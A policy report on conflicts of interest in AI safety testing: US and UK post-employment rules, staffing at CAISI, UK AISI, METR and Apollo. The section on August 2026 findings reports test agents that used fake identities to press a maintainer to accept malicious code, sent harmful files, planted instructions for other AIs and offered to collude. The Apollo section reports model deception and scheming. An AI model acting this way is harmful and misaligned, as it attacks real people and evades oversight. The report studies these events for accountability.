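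The main federal law on former officials, 18 U.S.C. 207, restricts their contact with the government on behalf of others but generally does not stop them from taking a job. Three of its restrictions matter most for someone who led the institute.

| Bar | Who it covers | Which matters | Whom they may not contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | All former executive branch employees | Matters with specific parties in which they took part personally and substantially | Federal agencies and courts |
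| Two years | All former executive branch employees | Matters with specific parties that were pending under their responsibility in their last year of service | Federal agencies and courts |
| One year | Senior officials, mainly defined by pay | Any matter on which they seek official action | Their former department, or in some cases only their part of it |

Each bar applies when the former official contacts the government on someone else's behalf and intends to influence it. The permanent bar lasts as long as the matter does. Violating any of these bars is a crime with the same maximum prison terms as under section 208.

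These rules apply to Kelly, who joined Anthropic, a lab that her institute tested. If she personally worked on the agreement that gave the institute access to Anthropic's models, she can never argue Anthropic's side of that agreement to a federal official. The same is true of any particular test in which she played a substantial part. If her staff ran a test during her last year without her involvement, she has to wait two years, until February 2027, before contacting the government about it.

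The one-year bar is broader because it also covers new matters and general policy. If Kelly's salary made her a senior official, she could not lobby her old department on Anthropic's behalf about anything until February 2026. Since then she has been free to contact it about a new standard or a model that the institute had not begun to test when she left.

It is less clear what happens when CAISI tests a new model under an old agreement, because that depends on whether the test is part of the same matter. To decide, officials consider whether the facts, issues and parties overlap and how much time has passed. Anthropic could argue that each model raises new questions, while a cautious ethics lawyer could reply that every test carries out the agreement the director helped negotiate.

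She can still help Anthropic behind the scenes by explaining to colleagues how government testers think, suggesting which arguments would persuade them, or editing a letter that someone else signs. She would break the law if she intended the government to know that the message came from her. But a lab that wants her knowledge rather than her contacts loses very little by keeping her out of meetings with the government.

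The bars also have an exception for scientific and technological information, which a former official may provide to the government under procedures that the agency accepts. This could be useful if a new model behaves dangerously and the person who understands the problem best has just left CAISI for the lab. But explaining a test result can be hard to distinguish from defending a model.

Biden's ethics pledge for political appointees had extended the one-year bar to two years. For the first year, it also prevented senior appointees from helping others behind the scenes to make contacts they could not make themselves. On his first day back in office, about two weeks before Kelly left, Trump revoked the order that created the pledge.

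Section 207 was written mainly to restrict former officials who sell access. It does much less to prevent the implicit bribe described in section 1, because a tester can hope for a job at a lab for years before starting the job talks that would require recusal. Britain's rules can delay the start of the job, as section 4 explains.

There is no public evidence that Kelly treated Anthropic leniently. Her institute and its British counterpart jointly published tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model in late 2024. British involvement offered some protection against favouritism, but two reports are too few to show whether the institute favoured either company. The change of administration gave Kelly an obvious reason to leave, so her later job does not show she had been planning to join a lab.

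### Dismissal as a threat to independence

Burns's removal suggests that a director with no ties to any lab could still fear losing the post if a finding displeases the White House. Conflict-of-interest rules do not address this fear, which could make the director harsh or lenient toward a company, depending on whether the administration likes it.

Suppose CAISI finds that Anthropic's latest model has better safeguards than its rivals. Publishing that finding might embarrass an administration that has called Anthropic a security risk. A director who remembers what happened to Burns might delay the report or give more space to the model's weaknesses. The director might also hesitate to criticise a company the president has praised.

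The Commerce Department is involved in these disputes. Straight Arrow News reported that in June 2026 the department cited national security when it made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's most capable models. CAISI is part of the same department, so if its tests inform such an order, outsiders need to know that the testers reached their findings before anyone decided what they should support.

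Burns lost his post under the administration that had selected him, apparently because of where he had worked rather than anything he had found. That differs from ordinary political change. New presidents usually replace senior officials, and Kelly, a Biden adviser, unsurprisingly left soon after Trump took office. An elected government is entitled to set the institute's priorities and choose a director who shares them.

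The administration accepted industry backgrounds in other AI roles. Its first AI czar, David Sacks, and its senior AI policy adviser, Sriram Krishnan, were both venture capitalists. Neither ran a testing body, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the administration objected to Burns's connection to one disfavoured company.

The White House has since become more involved in CAISI's daily work. CNA, citing The Information, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre. He invited them around April 2026, the month Burns lost his post. By October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

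The move may bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions about AI, as a White House official said it would, and a testing body is not much use if policymakers ignore it. But the move would also put the people who test a company's models under the supervision of those who decide how to treat that company. CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June, while Fall was director, so outsiders cannot check whether the move has changed them. There is no public evidence that Fall resigned over publication or any particular finding.

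Congress could give the director more protection. MeriTalk noted that Representative Jay Obernolte has called for a law making CAISI a permanent part of NIST. This would make the centre harder to abolish, but the president could still dismiss its director unless the law said otherwise. Congress could also require the president to explain a dismissal to it in advance, as he already must for inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies. A legal duty to publish test results might help more, because a new director could not easily suppress the previous director's findings.

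### Finding experts with no lab history

The simplest way to avoid conflicts like Burns's would be to hire people who have never worked for a lab. The appointments of Kelly and Fall suggest that this is possible for a director. Kelly knew the government's AI policy and Fall had managed large scientific programmes. A director can rely on technical staff to design the tests. But a director from outside the labs can still have a conflict of interest involving a former employer. Fall's former employer, MITRE, operates a cybersecurity research centre for NIST, so Fall might have needed to stay out of some decisions about MITRE's contracts.

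It is harder to staff the tests themselves from universities and national laboratories, which have many people who understand machine learning but few who have worked on the largest models before release. Some academics also consult for labs or receive money from them, so an academic post does not guarantee independence. In March 2026 CAISI invited AI experts to express interest in working there (Smith 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*).

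CAISI could instead borrow staff from universities and certain nonprofits, which federal law allows for a limited time. The borrowed experts can keep their permanent jobs. Private companies cannot lend staff under this programme, which keeps current lab employees out. But the borrowed experts still have to avoid matters that affect their home institution's finances, and they may hope to work for a lab later.

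It could also train its own experts, who would test several companies' systems and learn how frontier models fail. This training takes years. A lab could then offer the experts much higher salaries, and Section 207 would not stop them from accepting.

Burns's removal makes it harder for CAISI to recruit from the labs. A researcher who takes a job there already has to give up unvested shares, sell the rest and accept government pay. Now the researcher also risks losing the job within days, perhaps after selling shares they cannot buy back. Researchers at a company the administration dislikes have the most reason to stay away. If CAISI keeps hiring from the other labs, its staff could have friends and former colleagues at some of the companies they test but none at Anthropic.

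## The UK AI Security Institute and Britain's rules on later jobs

Britain has treated experience at a lab as a qualification for testing models. Former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff have held senior technical posts at UK AISI, and one of them also became the prime minister's AI adviser. When officials leave, the British government can make them wait before starting a new job or limit what they do in it, which American law mostly does not allow. But no statute backs the British rules, and the government does not have to publish its decisions about officials below the senior grades.

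### Recruiting from the labs

UK AISI began as a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 to focus its work on the most advanced models. By October 2024 it had dozens of researchers, some of whom Araujo and colleagues considered among the best AI safety experts in the world. AISI says it now has more than 100 technical staff and compares itself to a startup inside government.

The institute's leaders have come from AI labs, academia and intelligence. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist until he announced his departure in 2026, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, an intelligence agency.

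The institute cannot offer shares in a fast-growing company, so it has to attract people in other ways. When Irving appeals to potential recruits, he stresses the institute's mission and its access to senior decision-makers, and jokes that there are more important things than free lunch. Researchers who accept lower pay for these reasons are probably less tempted by a future lab salary. They may also think alike, since the same worries about AI drew them to the job.

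Secondment, the kind of staff loan that section 3 described for universities, could also make joining easier. A researcher on secondment from a lab would bring current knowledge, but would be testing the products of a company they expected to return to.

### Geoffrey Irving's moves into and out of government

Irving led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. In December 2023 he agreed to join the institute, and he started the following April. He explained in *Why I joined AISI* that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks. He also thought too few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice.

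He was also uneasy about working in a lab. He wrote that most people there meant well, but market forces constantly pushed them to put speed before caution. He also thought their safety work accelerated AI progress overall. The institute published his account to attract recruits, so it was bound to be favourable to the institute. Still, someone who leaves a lab because he distrusts its incentives seems less likely to protect it out of loyalty.

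Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that when he left DeepMind, he believed most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside a lab, because labs have better access to models and more computing power. He now calls this a mistake and partly blames his "AI lab blinders". Some research needs a lab, such as experiments on training at full scale, and lab researchers can easily come to see that research as the most important. Irving thinks this habit, together with cultural preferences and some groupthink, leads lab safety teams to choose from a narrow range of strategies.

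Irving's account is first-hand evidence of the shared outlook described in section 1. He noticed his bias after working elsewhere, which suggests that leaving a lab can correct the bias as well as spread it. But his account concerns his views on research priorities and does not show that the bias affected any model test.

Researchers' outlook affects some of the institute's work more than the rest. When labs already have defences, such as safeguards against the use of models to make biological weapons, testers can try to break them, and the result depends little on what the testers believe. When the institute began studying AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model working against its developers, no lab had such defences. Its researchers had to simulate some and then attack them. They also had to decide which dangers to simulate, so any blind spots they shared with the labs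 could have affected the whole exercise.

Irving gave family reasons for leaving. He planned to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, start a nonprofit for alignment research and continue to advise the institute. Like Christiano, he would hold two posts at once. The conflict is milder because a research nonprofit has no model for the institute to test, but the nonprofit could still apply for government grants or depend on labs for access to models. If it sought money from the institute, Irving would need to stay out of the decision.

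### An OpenAI recruit in Downing Street

Leung worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She started as an adviser on governance and policy and became governance lead in June 2022. BusinessCloud dates her move to the institute to October 2023, so there was little or no gap between her work at OpenAI and her senior post at a body that tests its models. The British rules on later jobs do not apply to people joining government. The American rule described in section 3 would have raised doubts about her working on tests of OpenAI's models during her first year.

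In August 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, made Jade Leung his AI adviser. She kept her job at the institute and divided her time between the two roles. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* says she would report directly to both Starmer and the technology secretary. Her duties included helping Britain benefit from AI and prepare for its effects.

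The two jobs may conflict. The government wants the labs to invest in Britain and provide technology for public services, and it signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. An adviser trying to make those partnerships succeed could be reluctant to see the institute embarrass a partner. But a chief technology officer who regularly speaks to the prime minister can also make sure he hears about a dangerous result. This question of political independence would arise even if Leung had never worked for OpenAI.

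Ian Hogarth, the institute's founding chair, came from technology investment. An investor's conflicts can be broader than a former employee's, because a portfolio may include labs, their suppliers and their customers. Selling shares in the labs would remove only the most obvious conflict. The institute's advice could also benefit a start-up that sells safety tests, or a fund that plans to invest in one. Rules on later jobs do not cover investments that someone already holds, so a chair has to disclose them, sell them or withdraw from decisions that affect them.

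### Who needs permission to take a job

The Business Appointment Rules govern the jobs that British ministers and officials take after leaving government. For officials, they address two mechanisms from section 1, the hope of a future job and the transfer of confidential information to a new employer. The UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* (2025) also recognises that the public benefits when people with government experience can move to other sectors. How strictly the rules apply depends on the official's grade.

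| Grade | How long the rules apply | When the official must apply | Who decides | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secretaries and directors general | Two years | For every new job | Usually the prime minister, on outside advice | Usually the advice, once the job begins or becomes public |
| Directors and deputy directors | Two years | Only if the job meets a trigger | The department | A summary of the advice and restrictions |
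| Everyone below | Normally one year | Only if the job meets a trigger | The department | Nothing routinely |

Model testers seem likely to meet at least three of the seven triggers that require an application. Two cover official dealings with the new employer, either any dealings in their last two years or repeated dealings at any time in their civil service career. The third is access through their work to commercially sensitive information about the employer's competitors. The other four concern government policy, decisions affecting the employer, lobbying and consultancy.

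Officials should get approval before they accept or announce a job. The department can approve it unconditionally, impose conditions or require a waiting period. No restriction can last longer than two years after the official leaves. Permanent secretaries, who run government departments, normally wait at least three months. Former members of the Cabinet normally do too, under the UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for ministers* (2025).

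The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* (2025) lists the conditions that the most senior officials can expect:

- They must never use or disclose privileged information from their time in government.
- They must avoid any contact with government that someone could reasonably see as lobbying.
- They must not work on bids for government money or contracts.

Officials at any level can face further restrictions. A department may keep them away from particular subjects or advise that a job is unsuitable if no condition would remove the risk.

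Suppose a mid-level tester has examined unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic offers her a job. She would have to apply for approval because she has dealt with Anthropic and seen a competitor's secrets. Her department might approve the job on condition that she wait six months and stay out of Anthropic's dealings with the institute.

The guidance gives the department reasons to be stricter or more lenient. It warns that delaying the new job cannot always make up for an official's exposure to commercially sensitive information. It also expects officials not to join a sector they regulated, but this may not apply to UK AISI staff because the institute has no regulatory powers. If an official worked at a lab before entering government, the department would count returning to that career in the official's favour. This is a sensible way to attract experts on temporary contracts,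 but it makes the rules more lenient for people who have already worked for labs.

The department also has an interest in approving the tester's new job, because a refusal could deter people at the labs from joining the department. If it imposes a waiting period, it can give her other work, and may consider paying her if no suitable work is available. Paying her to wait would cost the public money, but it would let the department protect secrets without penalising her.

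If she spent a year at a university first, she could then join Anthropic without applying for permission, unless her department had made an exception and extended the period for her post. She would still have to keep what she learned at the institute confidential. Details of unreleased models would probably be less valuable by then, but knowledge of how the institute designs its tests might stay useful for longer.

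The published rules mention civil servants on secondment to other organisations, but not outsiders on secondment to the civil service. It is unclear from the text how they would apply to a lab researcher who spent a year at the institute and then went back. The lab would not be a new employer, but it could benefit from the same information as one.

Outsiders would probably not see how a department handled any of this. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025), departments deal with the vast majority of applications themselves and do not have to publish the outcome for staff below deputy director. To find out how many testers had joined labs, and on what conditions, an outsider would have to rely on staff announcements and online profiles, which would not show any jobs that the department had refused to approve.

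### The end of ACOBA

Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the later jobs of ministers and the most senior officials. Its advice had no basis in law. If someone ignored it, ACOBA could publicise the breach and report it to ministers, who decided what to do. Its former chair Lord Pickles called it "toothless", according to the Institute for Government's *Jobs after government*.

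The rules have some force even without a statute. The Ministerial Code requires ministers to follow the advice, and the civil service's code requires the same of officials. Breaking the rules can also damage a person's reputation. But someone who has left government cannot lose a government job, and embarrassment may matter little to a researcher who never expects to return. The American restrictions on contact with government are narrower, but breaking them is a crime.

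ACOBA closed on 13 October 2025. Thomas-Symonds (2025), the minister responsible, announced that two existing watchdogs would take over its work. Sir Laurie Magnus, the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards, now advises former ministers. The Civil Service Commission advises the most senior officials and special advisers (political appointees). Unlike ACOBA, the Commission is a statutory body, but this does not give the rules legal force.

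The government left the rules unchanged, although it asked the Commission to review those for officials. It also decided that ministers who seriously breach the Ministerial Code should give up their severance pay, but it cannot force them to repay it without new legislation. ACOBA's final chair, Isabel Doverty, wrote to MPs on her last day that restructuring was not enough. *The end of Acoba* (Markson, 2025) reports that she wanted simpler and stronger rules and more commitment from departments. Departments decide on later jobs for most of the institute's staff, so her point about their commitment matters most for AI testing.

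### Rishi Sunak at Anthropic and Microsoft

Two of ACOBA's last published letters were about Rishi Sunak. As prime minister, he hosted the AI Safety Summit and launched the institute in November 2023. He left office in July 2024, and his part-time roles as a senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft became public in October 2025. The committee approved both jobs under almost identical conditions.

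ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Anthropic job imposed five conditions. The first has no time limit, while the others ran for two years from his last day in office:

1. He must not use or disclose privileged information from his time as a minister.
2. He could not lobby the UK government or its agencies for Anthropic, or use his government contacts to influence policy or win business for it.
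3. He could not advise Anthropic on bids or contracts relating to the government's work.
4. He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and only where this did not conflict with his time as prime minister.
5. He could not initiate any contact with the government on Anthropic's behalf.

The fourth condition probably stopped him from advising Anthropic on its relations with the institute, because he had helped decide what the institute would do. But he had been out of office for about 15 months when the job became public, so the four temporary conditions restricted him for only about nine months, until July 2026. Of the conditions, only the ban on using privileged information remains. Parliament's separate ban on paid lobbying also applies for as long as he is an MP.

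ACOBA considered three risks. The first was that the job might be a reward for something Sunak had done in office. He had never met Anthropic one-to-one, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a meeting Sunak held with AI companies in May 2023. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to Anthropic. ACOBA concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward.

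That test works best when a minister has favoured one company over its rivals. It is less useful in a small industry, where a general policy can help every leading company. ACOBA accepted that some of Sunak's policies could seem "beneficial to a company such as Anthropic, directly or indirectly". The institute may be an example, because its evaluations could support Anthropic's claim to take safety seriously, although they could also embarrass the company.

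The second risk was that Sunak knew things that would help Anthropic. Time, a change of government and the speed of AI development made this less likely, but ACOBA noted that it was hard to show everything he had learned was out of date. The third risk was his influence over former colleagues. ACOBA thought any contact he initiated would look like lobbying, whatever he intended, so it banned all such contact. Anthropic agreed in writing that other staff would deal with the government.

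Sunak said he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife founded. This reduces his personal gain, but the Cabinet Office's guidance for officials still treats a job as paid if the salary goes to charity. The charity and his reputation both benefit from his good relations with the company.

Microsoft had closer commercial ties to the government. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on that job cites an agreement worth about £9 billion of public spending over five years. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor, and Sunak had announced a £2.5 billion Microsoft investment in Britain while he was prime minister. But his government had also passed a competition law that regulators could use against Microsoft's cloud business. ACOBA still imposed almost the same conditions, because it thought the main risk came from his having been prime minister.

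Sunak's former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, had already joined Anthropic in May 2025, a year after leaving Downing Street. He had sat in on the May 2023 meeting with Amodei as an observer, and later applied for an advertised job in external affairs at Anthropic. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) barred him from engaging with the UK government on the company's behalf for two years from his departure, though he could respond if the government contacted him first. It also barred him from lobbying contacts he had made in other governments to win business for Anthropic, and from advising on policies he had helped to develop. These bans ended in May 2026.

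Neither man tested models, and there is no public evidence that either did Anthropic a favour in office. ACOBA relied mainly on what the applicants, the Cabinet Office and the companies told it, and it had limited powers to investigate. Its letters still show what the risks were, how the committee weighed them and what it prohibited. There is no similar public record for junior testers, although they may know far more about a rival's unreleased model than a former prime minister.

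### The findings of August 2026

On 4 August 2026, the institute revealed that AI agents had tried to deceive and attack real people during one of its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent must break into. The institute tested seven models on two ranges, in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyber attacks, to measure the most the models could do. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour.

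A review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, which occurred in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but he refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and hid instructions where other AI systems might follow them. One left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

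The institute also criticised itself for not reconsidering open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and for having nobody monitor the runs as they happened. Mistakes in the instructions led some agents to conclude that the task could not be solved within its intended limits. The institute said it planned to have METR, the evaluation nonprofit, review the incident independently.

Publishing all this is evidence of the institute's independence. The Business Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents engage in unauthorised acts in cybersecurity tests* notes that the institute gets access to the labs' models through voluntary agreements. It still named both companies within a week of discovering the problem, when it could have waited longer or left out their names if it wanted only to please them.

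Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, compared with 1 in 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those actions came mainly from one sustained effort by a single Mythos agent, so bias is not needed to explain the gap, even though Leung and Irving had both worked for OpenAI. Anthropic's recruitment of Sunak and Booth-Smith also did not stop the institute from publishing a result that looked worse for Anthropic.

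Publication does not prove independence, because the institute could hardly have kept the incident secret. It had to tell GitHub, which hosted the project. The project's maintainer had already challenged the malicious code in public. Anthropic had disclosed a similar problem in its own tests the week before, so journalists were already watching for more.

The institute also had its own reputation to protect. Its test had allowed agents to target members of the public, and it had reason to present this as an important discovery about AI rather than an avoidable accident. It described the behaviour as exactly the kind it exists to uncover. This may be true, but the institute was partly judging its own conduct. It also stressed that the public could not use the models in the configurations it had tested. This caveat was fair, but it also helped the labs.

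The labs had little reason to punish the institute. Anthropic thanked it for its leadership, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026), and OpenAI called for better testing standards across the industry. Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the AI-risk nonprofit CivAI, was harsher, telling Reuters that the incident suggested Anthropic understood its models less well than it believed.

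Outsiders also see only the findings that the institute chooses to release. They cannot tell whether it has softened or withheld others, so one damaging report is weak evidence of its usual practice. A regular record of all its tests, with reasons for any omissions, would be better evidence. It would also be better evidence if the institute published findings after a lab had asked it to delay them because they threatened a profitable release, particularly if the institute still needed that lab's permission to test its next model.

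## METR and the evaluators who come from the labs

In August 2026 METR became the outside reviewer for two attacks by AI agents on real targets. It investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents, and UK AISI planned to have it review the incident described in section 4. METR is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded by a former OpenAI researcher. It takes no payment from the labs, but it needs their permission to examine unreleased models and competes with them for staff.

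### Origins in the Alignment Research Center

METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, has worked with two labs. According to METR's *Beth Barnes* page, she worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting AI progress from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. At OpenAI she helped develop safety targets and checked code-writing models for signs of misalignment before release. She then built an evaluation team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC). The team became a separate nonprofit in December 2023, according to Longterm Wiki.

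The team made its name in early 2023 by testing OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR later rejected some people's description of this work as an audit. The team had signed confidentiality agreements, so it had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its results would affect the decision to release either model, and its access was too limited for a proper evaluation. METR also quotes a warning about GPT-4 that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, which is extra training that can bring out abilities a model does not otherwise show.

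The labs could therefore cite an outside check before the outside evaluators had the access or freedom to carry one out. It probably helped ARC that the labs knew its people. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) found that evaluations were voluntary and that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company had limited access. When companies choose whom to admit, a former colleague has an advantage over an equally capable stranger. This would produce a pool of evaluators with lab connections even if every evaluation organization hired purely on merit.

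### Who works at METR

By November 2026 METR's staff page listed 25 technical staff without their previous employers, but the earlier jobs of several are known. Tom Cunningham was an economist at OpenAI, and Rif A. Saurous published research from Google for many years. Ryan Greenblatt was a leading researcher at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and Ajeya Cotra worked for a charitable funder of AI safety research. METR's president came from government. His page on METR's site, *Chris Painter*, describes his time as a fellow at the US Defense Department's AI centre and his earlier work on machine learning in medicine and biotechnology.

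METR has recruited from labs, other nonprofits, philanthropy and government, but these examples do not show what share of its staff once worked for a lab, or how many people have left METR to join one. The number who left for labs is more relevant to the implicit bribe described in section 1. METR could easily publish both figures by adding past employers to its staff list and recording where people go when they leave.

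In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes argued that METR needs people who follow the latest safety research and might otherwise work at a lab, because it has to assess increasingly complex arguments about why a model is safe. These arguments depend on details of how a company trained the model and designed its safeguards. She described recruitment as the main limit on METR's research, and said that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies made hiring harder.

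People who choose METR have turned down much higher pay at the labs, which suggests that they care about something besides money. But a METR researcher who takes on a mortgage or has children can usually still find a much better-paid job at one of the companies that METR assesses.

### What METR refuses and what it accepts

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Most of its funding comes from donations. In her fundraising post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made or directed by a frontier lab employee. The newer rule removes an obvious weakness, because many lab employees hold shares that could lose value after a damaging report. As worded, the rule does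 not cover former employees, who may hold the same shares.

METR's refusal of company money also does not separate it from everyone who profits when a lab does well. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. Both men invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. There is no public evidence that either has tried to influence a METR finding, and Tallinn has spent years warning about the dangers of AI.

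UK AISI also funds METR, so in the planned review of AISI's August incident, METR would be judging the conduct of one of its own funders. METR's rule against taking money from labs was not designed for this situation. Disclosing the funding in the review would at least let readers take it into account.

The labs also give METR a lot of free access to their models. Barnes listed this among METR's conflicting incentives, and wrote that several labs provide it for research even when METR is not evaluating their models. If a lab withdrew this access, METR would have to pay a large bill or do less research. Losing access to unreleased models would be worse, because METR could not buy it.

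METR's *Featured Research* shows how much METR depends on companies' cooperation. Of the 22 risk assessments it lists, it marks 19 as partnerships and three as having no company involvement. Those three all covered publicly downloadable models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, so every listed assessment of an American lab's model had a company's help.

### Conflicts, secrets and drafts

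METR says that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority. It promises to mitigate conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose any that remain in the relevant assessment. The value of this promise depends on what METR counts as a conflict. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that two METR researchers co-wrote (see section 9), would recuse evaluators if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in the company being assessed. Friendships with a lab's safety team are harder to cover with a rule, because the field is so small that almost everyone would have something to declare.

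METR also has to protect what the labs tell it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a few METR staff may see. The system mainly guards against leaks in conversation and from computers, but it also limits the damage that one dishonest employee could do. It should reduce the harm if a METR researcher joins a lab, because that person will know fewer secrets of the lab's rivals. But the same levels apply to information about METR's funding and its relationships with labs, so some ties that outsiders would want to know about may be confidential.

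METR said in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required the right to review and approve the text, because METR had received sensitive information. It added that this was not true of its other published reports. The disclosure is to METR's credit, but readers cannot tell what the report would have said without that review.

METR tried a different arrangement in 2026, when it assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR's own account, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, explains the next steps:

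1. METR wrote a private report for each company.
2. The company decided which of its non-public evidence could appear in the public version.
3. METR published one report covering all four companies.

METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This arrangement is better than letting companies approve the whole text, because a company can protect a secret without controlling the verdict, and readers learn whether the missing evidence mattered. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, and a company that disliked the outcome could decline to take part next time.

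METR's advice to the labs creates a different problem. METR developed an early version of the safety policies in which labs promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable, and many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. METR's *Published company policies* still offers help to labs that are considering one. METR also reviews risk reports that labs write under such policies, and it published four assessments of Anthropic's reports and internal systems between October 2025 and May 2026. If the approach is flawed, METR would have to criticise an idea it helped to spread. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should not sell advice to companies they evaluate, by analogy with the rules for financial auditors. METR gives its advice away, so it has no profit at stake, but pride in its own idea could still affect its judgement.

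### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, a London organisation founded in 2023, shows that an evaluator can become close to a lab without coming from one. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, was an academic machine learning researcher. Apollo specialises in tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Like METR, it depends on labs for access to models before release.

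The best evidence of Apollo's independence is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It reports that Apollo tested an early version of the model and found so much deception that it advised against releasing that version. This was the advice that an evaluator trying to please its customer would least want to give. Anthropic attributed the problem to a fault in training that it had since largely corrected. The arrangement still had limits, since Anthropic decided whether the correction was good enough.

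Four months later, Apollo and OpenAI published joint research on reducing scheming. They trained versions of two OpenAI models to follow explicit rules against hidden actions. In the larger model, o3, the rate of hidden actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a set of tests. The collaboration let Apollo see the models' reasoning, which ordinary testers often cannot. The researchers used this access to qualify their result, reporting that the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

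Apollo helped to invent this method, so it would have a stake in the result if OpenAI used the method in a future model and asked Apollo to test that model. METR faces a similar difficulty with safety policies, though these affect any particular model less directly. Having staff sell their shares or wait a year after leaving a lab would not help in either case. A practical answer is for a different evaluator to test the method, but that requires more evaluators with access than the field has had.

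METR takes the stricter position on payment from labs, which is to decline it. In November 2025 OpenAI said that it offers outside assessors compensation, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the result. An evaluator that accepts payment won't necessarily be lenient, but it has to consider whether the lab will hire it again.

### Evidence of a shared pool

Researchers who study AI evaluation have noticed that few people do this work and that many of them know one another. For *Going pro*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts on behalf of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which both study how technology affects society. The interviewees had experience in auditing AI, evaluating models, writing technical standards, or training and certifying people. Kalkar and colleagues cite this study for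 the claim that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with lab staff and the evaluators whom labs contract.

Fifteen interviews can show how insiders see their field, but not how much the builders and checkers of AI systems overlap. The study also covered the checking of AI systems in general, including recruitment software, whose builders and checkers need not know one another. The overlap could be greater for frontier models than the interviews suggest, and the staff lists described above are at least consistent with the claim.

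Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva went further in their September 2026 work for CDT, warning of the "monoculture" mentioned in section 1. They reported "much cultural or social entanglement" between many current evaluators and lab employees, and similar schools of thought about the risks of AI. Kalkar and colleagues relay this as an observation, without counting evaluators or relationships. The CDT work should not count as fully separate support for the first study, because Miranda Bogen worked on both.

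Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations that want independent testing to cover everyday harms and the companies that use AI, as well as the catastrophic risks that concern METR. They have an interest in the subject, because a wider remit would create more work for groups like theirs. But they are right that the difference in outlook affects what evaluators look for. METR's stated purpose is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes, above all the loss of control over AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues would also test whether a system is accessible to disabled people and how it changes the services that use it. Section 1 suggested that a sign of a shared outlook would be that outsiders choose different tests.

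Evaluators who share a lab's outlook can still be tough on it. If they believe that AI could escape human control, they have a strong reason to find evidence of it, and a lab has little reason to welcome such evidence. The more likely failure is that they test rigorously for one kind of danger while nobody with access examines another.

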